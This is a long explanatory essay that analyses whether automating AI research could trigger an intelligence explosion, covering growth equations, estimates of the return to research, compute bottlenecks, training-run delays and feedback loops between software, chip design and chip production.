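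Some results in AI R&D are easy to check. For example, a computer can measure in minutes whether a change makes code run faster. But testing whether a new training method works at full scale may take an expensive training run, and finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing may take years. Training a model on more of its own text can't provide this information. The information has to come from experiments, which need compute and time, or from people who already have it.

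### How much of AI progress is better data?

People already supply much of the data that improves AI models. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that better data accounts for "a large fraction" of what forecasters call algorithmic progress, a weaker claim than his title makes. His best example is Qwen3, a 2025 model that is far better than Llama 2, from 2023, even though he considers their design and training setup practically identical. He attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that match the tasks people care about. AI companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers, and they build copies of popular websites for models to practice on. Millidge doubts that such a laborious process would suddenly turn into runaway growth.

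He based this mostly on experience and suggested testing it by training old and new model designs on old and new data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, reports a small experiment of this kind with public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7.

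This supports Millidge, but only for pretraining tiny models. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have more room for low-quality text, and many design improvements are valuable because they make huge training runs possible. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in pretraining efficiency to innovations that help more as compute grows. A small experiment would largely miss these gains. The terminology is also confusing, since Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* includes better data in "algorithmic progress" but concedes that the term is probably a misnomer.

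If data matters this much, the effect on the loop depends on how developers get it. AI systems could automate data selection fairly easily, by training small models on different selections and comparing their scores. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits this point to Ryan Greenblatt, and accepts that automated research could speed up data progress a lot. But most of the datasets in its experiment were selected from the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much selection can improve a fixed collection. AI systems can also write new practice problems, as they already do at some companies, but these are most useful if there is a reliable way to check the answers. Collecting knowledge that exists only in experts' heads, or discovering knowledge that nobody has yet, is harder to automate.

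### What the premise requires

A model can produce a better one if some of its outputs are better than its usual work and a check can identify them. Neither condition depends on whether the model has reached human level. AlphaZero met both while it was still playing almost at random, and a system far above human level could fail to meet them if it ran out of problems that it solved only some of the time.

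Nothing in this process suggests a square law either. On a fixed set of problems, the gains have to shrink, since a model that already solves 90% of them has only 10% left to learn. To keep improving, each generation needs harder problems whose answers can still be checked. In Go, a stronger opponent provides these problems automatically, but in AI research a person or an AI system has to create them.

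## Does AI research get harder faster than AI gets better at it?

A better AI system is a better researcher, but further improvements are harder to find because people and earlier systems have already made the easiest ones. Whether the feedback loop speeds up or dies out depends on which effect is stronger. Economists have modelled the same two effects in human research for decades, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from one of their equations.

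### From human researchers to AI researchers

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed that technology advances according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. With $\lambda = 0.5$, twice as many researchers make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them end up trying the same things. The exponent $\beta$, which is above 0, describes how ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 1$, the percentage growth that a given group of researchers can achieve halves each time technology doubles.

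A fixed number of researchers therefore achieves less and less growth. To keep the growth rate constant, $L^\lambda$ has to rise as fast as $A^\beta$, so each doubling of research effort pays for $\lambda/\beta$ doublings of technology. This ratio is the return to research:

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

If $r$ is 0.5, research effort has to quadruple for technology to double. If $r$ is 2, an increase of 41% is enough.

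In the models that Ord reviews, $A$ stands for algorithmic efficiency and AI supplies all the labour. The workforce is then $L = CA$, where $C$ is the compute available for running AI researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

With $C$ fixed, this is the growth equation with a feedback exponent of $p = 1 + \lambda - \beta$. (Ord calls this exponent $r$, but here $r$ always means the return to research.) Growth is super-exponential when $\lambda$ exceeds $\beta$, that is, when $r$ exceeds 1. The threshold is essentially the same as in Burtsev's model, with $\lambda$ in place of the gain that carries over into research and $\beta$ in place of the hardening rate. The formula applies once AI does all the research. Today's mixture of human and AI work, which Cunningham and colleagues have tried to calibrate, needs separate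 treatment.

### The square as a limiting case

The square law ($p = 2$) requires $\lambda$ to exceed $\beta$ by 1. Since $\lambda$ is at most 1 and $\beta$ can't be negative, this happens only when $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. A thousand researchers would have to make progress a thousand times as fast as one, and improvements could never get harder to find as progress accumulated. Any duplicated work or rise in difficulty makes the exponent smaller than 2.

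These are the values in a classic growth model that Paul Romer published in 1990, according to *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to measure research returns. They fit history badly. Research effort in the United States grew by about 5% a year between 1948 and 2014, a more than 25-fold increase overall. In Romer's model, productivity growth should have sped up by the same factor, but it averaged 1.4% a year, with no such acceleration.

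Since $\beta = \lambda/r$, the exponent can also be written as

$$p = 1 + \lambda\left(1 - \frac{1}{r}\right)$$

The return to research determines whether $p$ is above or below 1, and $\lambda$ determines how far. Without duplication, a return of 2 gives an exponent of 1.5, a return of 4 gives 1.75 and a return of 10 gives 1.9.

The limit of 2 depends on the assumption that $\lambda$ can't exceed 1. When Erdil and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ in four areas of software without assuming this, their central values ranged from 1.26 to 2.14. But they had only one figure for the rate of progress in each area, and the estimates were very uncertain. The 90% interval for the highest was 0.4 to 11. A $\lambda$ above 1 would mean that the second thousand researchers add more than the first thousand did. That could happen in a young field where people build quickly on one another's work, but a meta-analysis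 that Erdil and colleagues cite found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers. So 2 is a reasonable but unproven upper limit.

Someone defending the square law could also change the scale. If $A$ grows at a rate proportional to $A^{1.1}$, then $B = A^{0.1}$ grows at a rate proportional to $B^2$. In this model, every super-exponential loop follows a square law when progress is measured by some power of $A$. But the new scale doesn't make progress any faster, since $B$ doubles only when $A$ has risen 1,024-fold. It also can't move a loop across the threshold, because raising $A$ to a positive power never turns an exponent below 1 into one above 1.

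### Ten doublings with three exponents

Each time $A$ doubles, its percentage growth rate changes by a factor of $2^{p-1}$, so the next doubling takes $2^{1-p}$ times as long. The table tracks $A$ through ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold increase, assuming the first takes six months.

| Feedback exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | Singularity |
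|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 107% | 11 months | 7.0 years | never |
| 1.1 | 93% | 3.2 months | 3.7 years | at 7.5 years |
| 2 | 50% | 9 hours | just under 1 year | at 1 year |

With an exponent of 1, the ten doublings would take five years. As in Burtsev's model, crossing the threshold changes little at first. The third doubling takes 6.9 months with an exponent of 0.9 and 5.2 months with an exponent of 1.1. Of the exponents compared here, only an exponent of 2 produces the sudden takeoff in the popular argument. All ten doublings then take one year, and the first takes half of it.

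### Why harder research need not stop the loop

Diminishing returns are probably the most common objection to an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that good ideas get harder to find, so constant research effort can't be expected to keep producing improvements at the same pace. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Steve Newman makes the related point that AI could help improve itself without causing runaway growth.

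The AI researcher François Chollet used science as his main example in a 2017 essay, *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet its progress looks roughly linear, even though the effort has grown exponentially. He blamed this partly on early researchers taking the easiest discoveries, and partly on cooperation getting harder as a field grows. These two effects correspond to $\beta$ and $\lambda$, respectively, in Jones's equation.

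The sceptics are right that research gets harder, but this isn't enough to stop the loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows why with a toy model. At the start, the available hardware can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double AI's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers.

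Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need 3 months for the 6 papers, and then four researchers need 4.5 months for the 18, so progress slows down. If the two doublings instead take 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. Research gets harder in both cases, but because the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up as long as the number of papers per doubling rises by less than a factor of 2.

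If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by half each time, the twentieth doubling takes about 4,400 papers, up from 2 for the first. But by then the hardware can run more than 500,000 AI researchers, who finish the work in about six hours. A constant return above 1 is therefore enough for acceleration, however hard research becomes. The return is about 1.7 in this example and 0.63 in the one where progress slows.

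Research on computer chips got much harder, but the return stayed high. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. This increase, which sceptics often quote, is about four doublings of research effort. Over the same four decades or so, the density of chips doubled about 21 times, so the return was roughly 5. Forethought cites estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for AI chips, measured against research spending, although it warns that they may be somewhat too high.

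Chollet's comparison between exponential effort and linear progress doesn't settle the matter either. In Jones's equation, exponential effort eventually produces exponential growth in $A$, whatever the return to research. This growth looks linear on a logarithmic scale, such as the Elo rating in chess. The return affects how steep the line is, so a straight line isn't evidence that the return is below 1. Science also differs from the AI loop because its discoveries don't directly multiply the number of researchers.

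*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a more recent version of the objection. Yearly spending on AI research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. The paper argues that in an intelligence explosion, each improvement should need less effort than the last. This is a mistake, since the toy model explodes even though each doubling takes more papers than the one before. MMLU is also a poor measure of diminishing returns because scores can't exceed 100%.

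A loop below the threshold can still be fast. Suppose that AI software doubles in a month when AI first takes over all the research, but the return $r$ is only 0.7. Forethought calculates that each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, and software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Such a loop also amplifies growth in outside inputs such as compute. If compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows $r/(1-r)$ times as fast, which is the same rate as compute when $r$ is 0.5 and four times that rate when $r$ is 0.8.

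### Estimates of the return to research

The simplest way to estimate $r$ is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. Bloom and colleagues used a similar method for the whole US economy and, assuming $\lambda = 1$, found that $\beta$ was about 3.1, which makes $r$ about 0.32. An AI loop with these values would have an exponent of −1.1, and each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

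However, Erdil and colleagues found the evidence behind this estimate weak. Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 66 years of data are only about as useful as three years for telling $\lambda$ and $\beta$ apart. By the usual statistical standard, the data don't even establish that the measured research effort affected productivity. This is more likely because the measure of effort is poor, or because the effect is hard to detect in an economy where so much else is changing, than because research is useless.

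Software is closer to AI research, and the most detailed data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Erdil and colleagues calculated how much less computation successive versions from 2013 to 2024 needed to play equally well. They measured research effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so simple division gives a return of 2.4. But a statistical model of the full history gives only 0.83. Simple division is reliable only when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth, and in Stockfish they hadn't. The fitted values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are 0.39 and 0.48, which make the feedback exponent 0.92, close to the slowest case in the table above.

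Erdil and colleagues studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and two older kinds of software. They combined the single rate of progress in each field with deliberately vague starting assumptions, and measured research effort by counting the people publishing papers. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended this kind of analysis to language models. The newest estimate, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), compares how fast AI models have become cheaper to run with how fast the staff of AI companies has grown.

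The last column of the next table gives the exponent that each central estimate implies if $\lambda$ is 1, the value that puts $p$ as far from 1 as the model allows. The intervals are 90% or 95%.

| Field | Source | Return to research | Interval | Exponent if $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | Bloom and colleagues | 0.32 | not given here | −1.1 |
| Stockfish | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 0.8 |
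| Efficiency of running AI | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 1.1 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 1.2 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.4 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 1.5 |
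| Logic-puzzle (SAT) solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 1.7 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, which is some evidence for self-sustaining acceleration. But only the intervals for language models and SAT solvers lie entirely above 1, and none of the central estimates supports a square law.

The estimate for language models seems the most relevant, but it is sensitive to who counts as a researcher. As Chan and colleagues point out, Ho and Whitfill counted people who published papers in each field. This count can miss people who contributed to progress if the field is defined too narrowly, or include people who didn't if it is defined too broadly. Tadepalli instead uses the number of company staff, which has grown about 2.4-fold a year. If the workforce had grown by 60% a year with the same progress in efficiency, Tadepalli's estimate of the return would be almost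 2 instead of 1.07.

The estimates may also be too low. Most leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better harnesses, and measure efficiency rather than new abilities. Forethought suggests that correcting each omission could raise the estimates by up to a factor of two, and puts the return for AI software at about 1 to 4. These adjustments are educated guesses. Epoch AI also thinks that some earlier analyses underestimated software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely.

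However, past software progress happened while compute was growing quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on extra compute. For this reason, Forethought lowers its range to about 0.5 to 2 when hardware is fixed. This range extends well above and below the threshold, which seems about right given the evidence.

### How fast the loop would accelerate

Chan and colleagues use the average of Ho and Whitfill's results in three areas of AI to estimate how fast an explosion could be. The averages are 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, so the feedback exponent is 1.39. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace for training efficiency, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

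This calculation uses a value of $\lambda$ above 1, which Jones's model rules out. The data constrain the return to research better than they constrain $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, so it makes sense to keep the return at 1.39 and try other values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ it takes about 44. So people who agree on the return could still disagree by years about how long the explosion would take.

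### More researchers or better ones?

In Jones's equation, enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, research consists of many tasks, and AI can do only some of them at first. Efficiency determines how much work a given amount of compute can do on those tasks, and capability determines how many of the tasks AI can do.

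Self-sustaining acceleration requires both AI's efficiency and its capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Improving only capability lets AI take on more tasks, but leaves less compute for each one. The lower of the two returns therefore determines whether progress keeps accelerating. This doesn't require AI to automate every task, as long as the share of work that needs people shrinks quickly enough.

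Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency partly from the fall in the compute that models need to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with three estimates from training, this suggests AI gets about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff grows almost as fast, so the return is only just above 1.

Tadepalli measures capability with the METR time horizon and the time that skilled people need for each of METR's tasks. If AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After removing the horizon growth that came from extra compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. This looks comfortably high, but it assumes that METR's tasks are a good guide to much longer research projects and that AI can do every task below a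 certain length. For example, an AI system may be unable to judge which experiments are worth running, even when a person could decide in a few minutes.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. A more robust result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest did. Better measurements of efficiency progress would therefore do more to settle the question than better measurements of all the other inputs combined.

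### Would the return stay above 1?

These estimates come from past data, and the return could fall before or during an explosion. AI researchers have already made some large one-time improvements. Tadepalli's examples are removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data.

The return must also eventually fall below 1 as software approaches the limits of what a fixed amount of hardware can do. Forethought sees no good reason to expect these limits to be only slightly above the level of the first AI systems that can do all AI research. People are probably the first animals intelligent enough to do science, rather than the most intelligent possible. Training the first such AI systems will also probably use far more computation than a human brain uses by adulthood, which suggests that training could become much more efficient.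 These are good reasons to expect room for improvement, but the return depends on how hard the remaining improvements are to find, and many could be very hard to find.

Duplication could become a bigger problem too. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested equations like Jones's mostly on growth of a few percent a year. An explosion would increase the research workforce far more quickly. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, so extra researchers can't start on the second step until someone finishes the first. If $\lambda$ fell close to zero as the workforce grew, the exponent would be about $1 - \beta$, and the loop would slow down whatever the return had been before.

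The size of an explosion therefore depends on how quickly the return falls. Suppose the return starts at 1.4, with $\lambda = 1$, and falls by 0.05 each time efficiency doubles. It reaches 1 after eight doublings, when AI is 256 times as efficient, but progress is then only about 2.7 times as fast as at the start. If the return falls by 0.01 per doubling instead, it stays above 1 for forty doublings, and progress becomes about 90 times as fast. AI would then have to be a trillion times as efficient, which may well be impossible on fixed hardware.

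## Would computing power and training time hold the loop back?

Most estimates of the return to research compare progress with the number of researchers. But researchers can't know whether an idea for a better AI system works until they test it, and tests need compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its R&D compute in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A million AI researchers would have far more ideas to test on the same chips, and running them would take up some of those chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

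Whether a lack of compute would stop the loop depends mostly on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Tadepalli left this question out of the simulations in which both returns exceeded 1 about half the time, so a lack of compute could still prevent an explosion in some of the runs where they did.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants the same results at the lowest cost will use about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher.

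Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 tests a year, and no idea is useful until it has been tested. If its researchers already produce 100 ideas a year, hiring more of them achieves nothing. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is then 0, which makes them perfect complements. Now suppose a researcher could always work out the result of a test on paper in a month. The laboratory could then replace all its compute with extra labour, so the elasticity would be infinite and the two inputs would be perfect substitutes.

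Real research is somewhere in between. Researchers can save compute by choosing ideas more carefully, trying them on small models first, or designing one experiment that answers several questions. How far they can take this is unclear. A standard formula for total research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

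where $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is labour, both starting at 1. The halves mean that the laboratory initially spends as much on one as on the other. The table shows how much research effort increases if only labour does.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
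| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | 250,000 | none |

With an elasticity below 1, compute caps research effort, at 2 times the starting level if the elasticity is 0.5 and 512 times if it is 0.9. People who agree that compute is a bottleneck could therefore still disagree about whether AI researchers would double the speed of research or multiply it by hundreds.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) replaced the number of researchers in Jones's equation with research effort of this kind. They assumed that AI can do everything a human researcher does and that the amount of hardware is fixed. If the elasticity is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still a return to research $r$ above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, $r$ has to exceed 1 divided by labour's share of research spending. If that share is one half, $r$ has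 to exceed 2, and among the central estimates for software in the previous section, only the one for SAT solvers is that high. If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as progress accumulates. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

These conditions describe the long run. At any moment, progress accelerates if $r$ times labour's current weight in research is above 1. With an elasticity below 1, that weight shrinks as AI researchers multiply, so a loop might accelerate for a while and then fade. With an elasticity above 1, the weight grows, so progress can slow at first and accelerate later. For example, if the elasticity is 2, $r$ is 1.5 and labour starts with a weight of one half, progress begins to accelerate once the AI workforce has quadrupled.

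### Two estimates that disagree

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from how AI companies responded as compute got cheaper relative to researchers. They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The data included staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and estimates of the compute used to train each company's models.

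As compute became cheaper relative to labour, companies increased their compute per employee so much that it took up a growing share of their research spending. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, so labour and compute are good substitutes.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. A company needs to know whether an idea works in models close to the size of its largest ones, and those models keep growing. The price of such an experiment has therefore risen faster than wages, even though each unit of compute has become cheaper. If companies spend a growing share of their money on something whose relative price is rising, they probably find it hard to replace. In this version, the estimated elasticity of substitution between researchers and experiments is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable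 from 0. At 0, adding researchers without adding experiments would achieve nothing.

There are reasons to distrust both estimates. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the result, but it changed it completely. The estimate based on experiments has worse data. Companies rarely publish how they divide compute between research and training, so Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that it could make the estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in 2024 implies that it spent nine times as much on research compute as on training compute, although Epoch may count different things as research.

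The estimates hold up reasonably well in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks. Using only DeepMind, which has the best wage data, gives estimates of 2.30 and −0.01. But when they calculated compute prices differently, the higher estimate fell to 0.89. They call this result qualitatively similar, which seems generous because their model treats values just above and just below 1 very differently.

Even if the low estimate is right, researchers could ease the compute bottleneck by running smaller experiments. If they can predict how an idea will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, they can run a thousand times as many useful experiments with the same compute. A fixed advantage of this kind doesn't change the condition for an explosion, but AI researchers who kept getting better at such predictions would keep easing the bottleneck.

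Ho and Whitfill concluded in 2025 that the debate needs experiments, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest several. An AI company could give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. It could save money by adding AI agents instead of people. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

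The survey might not settle much. If doubling both inputs doubles progress, the formula above implies that doubling only the researchers raises progress by 33% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% with an elasticity of 2, and few managers could tell those increases apart. With ten times the labour, the increases are 82% and 333%, which would be easy to distinguish. AI agents make it affordable to add that much labour, so the version of the experiment that uses them could be more informative as well as cheaper.

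### Improvements that need scale

Better algorithms might depend on growing compute. According to a widely used estimate, they made pretraining about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which improvements were responsible. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

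Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes that matter more in larger training runs. The larger is the switch from the LSTM, an older network design that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much for a harder one. If that trend held up to 2023 training budgets, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM. The other change is a 2022 correction to the balance between model size and training data, which adds a factor of 3.7.

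On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. For very small training runs, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 rely on a long extrapolation. Those figures also leave a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which could come from better data or many small improvements. The study stops in 2023, before the reinforcement learning that has greatly improved recent models. But the main finding is fairly robust, because the two changes would still account for most of the reconstructed gain if the measured difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's trends were off by a quarter.

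Past progress is a less reliable guide to what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware, because measured efficiency gains can come from using more compute. Suppose a developer trains the same modern kind of transformer with 4.1 times as much compute every year, the historical rate for notable models. Its efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. The apparent growth comes from buying enough chips to benefit more from an old invention.

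Gundlach and colleagues point out that these improvements are also hard to discover with little compute, because they can look unimpressive in small tests. An AI researcher could think of an architecture as important as the transformer, try it on a tiny model and discard it. Better judgement about small experiments would help only if they contain some sign of what happens at scale.

### If compute stopped growing

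Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme model to show where this could lead. The usual assumption is that capability, $C$, is the product of algorithmic efficiency and training compute, $T$, so that doubling one is worth as much as doubling the other. Their alternative is

$$C = \min(A, T) \cdot T$$

Suppose $T$ is 100 and $A$ is 10, which makes capability 1,000. Doubling $A$ doubles capability, and raising $A$ to 100 brings capability to 10,000. After that, better algorithms make no difference because there isn't enough compute to use them. If $T$ then doubles, the ceiling rises to 40,000, but AI researchers have to improve the algorithms again to reach it.

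Even in this model, a loop on fixed hardware could still improve AI a great deal if today's algorithms are far from the best that today's hardware can run. The model implies a ceiling on that improvement, but nothing in it suggests that the ceiling is close.

Cunningham and colleagues give another explanation for the historical pattern. Developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to keep buying more compute and looked for ways to use it. If their supply of compute had been fixed, they might have looked for and found different algorithms. This is hard to rule out from past data, because compute has grown throughout the period.

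### How short can a generation be?

Even with plenty of compute, training and experiments take time, and by Ord's theorem growth stays finite unless generation times shrink towards zero. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months. Fine-tuning an existing model is much faster. It takes many months to put a new chip technology into factories and produce a stock of the new chips, and years to build a new factory.

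These delays matter more the faster the researchers are. For AI researchers who work 50 times as fast as people, waiting three months for a training run is like a person waiting more than 12 years. They could do other work in the meantime, but not work that depends on the result.

Some improvements don't require a new model. A better harness helps as soon as it is ready, and fine-tuning can teach an existing model some new skills. But a new network design or a better pretraining method usually means training a model from scratch, so its benefits arrive only when the run ends.

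Developers can use efficiency gains to shorten these runs. Suppose training becomes four times as efficient. A developer could spend another three months on a run with four times the effective compute (physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), or repeat the old run in about three weeks. It could also double the effective compute and halve the time. If every generation brought the same gain and the developer always chose this compromise, the runs would take 90, 45, 22 and 11 days, and so on, for a total of no more than 180 days. Retraining therefore doesn't necessarily stop the loop from accelerating, but it slows the loop because the developer uses part of each gain to shorten training instead of increasing capability.

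Training runs can't get shorter forever. Each adjustment to the weights starts from the result of the previous one, so a run with a given number of adjustments takes some minimum time. Developers also need time to test the finished model.

Such delays rule out some of the more extreme scenarios unless training changes greatly. Forethought puts the theoretical limit on the speed of progress at about 100 times the recent pace, with effective training compute doubling every day or so. At that pace, if training runs still took three months, each model would need about $10^{27}$ times as much effective compute as the one before it.

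### Could AI supply its own compute?

A shortage of compute is a weaker objection if AI can help produce more compute. Forethought divides the feedback loop into three, one for software and two for hardware. It roughly estimates the odds that each loop could sustain accelerating progress on its own, leaving out human obstacles such as regulation and war.

| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay | Odds of acceleration |
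|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research and engineering | about 3 months | 50% |
| Chip technology | research and design at chip companies and their suppliers | many months | 65% |
| Chip production | building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | years | 80% |

The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Chip production is the most likely because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, as long as raw materials don't run short. If the robots also improve their own designs, output more than doubles. Forethought puts the probability of acceleration at 75% for the first two loops together and 90% for all three.

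Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can easily collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research often depends on physical experiments and on skills that experts teach one another in person. Automating chip production would require advanced robots, an area where AI has made relatively slow progress. So a fast software explosion might reach its limits, and further AI progress would then depend on new hardware. If software never accelerated on its own, a slower explosion could still begin once robots could build chip factories.

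Forethought's *Once AI Research Is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the same odds for the separate loops and cites mathematical work by the economists Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden as a basis for them. Halperin and Houlden also co-wrote *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a general model of how such loops combine. In the model, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive, and a richer economy pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns.

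Cunningham and colleagues give the exact condition using a matrix of how strongly each input speeds up its own growth and that of the others. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue is above 1, much as in Burtsev's network of laboratories. For example, suppose software has a feedback exponent of 0.9 and hardware has one of 0.5, so progress in each would slow down without the other. If a 1% improvement in either also makes progress in the other 0.3% faster, the largest eigenvalue is 1.06 and the two together accelerate. A bottleneck in one loop therefore doesn't rule out an explosion.

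Reinvested revenue connects the loops too. A better model earns more money, which pays for more chips, and these help to train the next model and run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI by adding up three effects:

- the core loop, in which better AI improves algorithms
- the economic loop through training compute and data
- the economic loop through compute for AI researchers and their experiments

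If their strengths were 0.4, 0.45 and 0.2, for instance, none would come close to sustaining acceleration alone, but their total of 1.05 would be just enough. This version assumes that investment in compute and data rises in proportion to output.

Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. Fully automating software research, together with only 5% automation in other sectors, produced a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, which is a substantial condition. The singularity also can't be literal if generations have a minimum length. At today's speed, six years allows only a few rounds of factory building, so most of the early acceleration would have to come from software and better chip designs.

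The economic loop is already operating inside AI companies, but Cunningham and colleagues note that investors pay for much of the expansion because they expect later revenue. The loop could therefore weaken quickly if investors lost confidence. Local opposition can also weaken it, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

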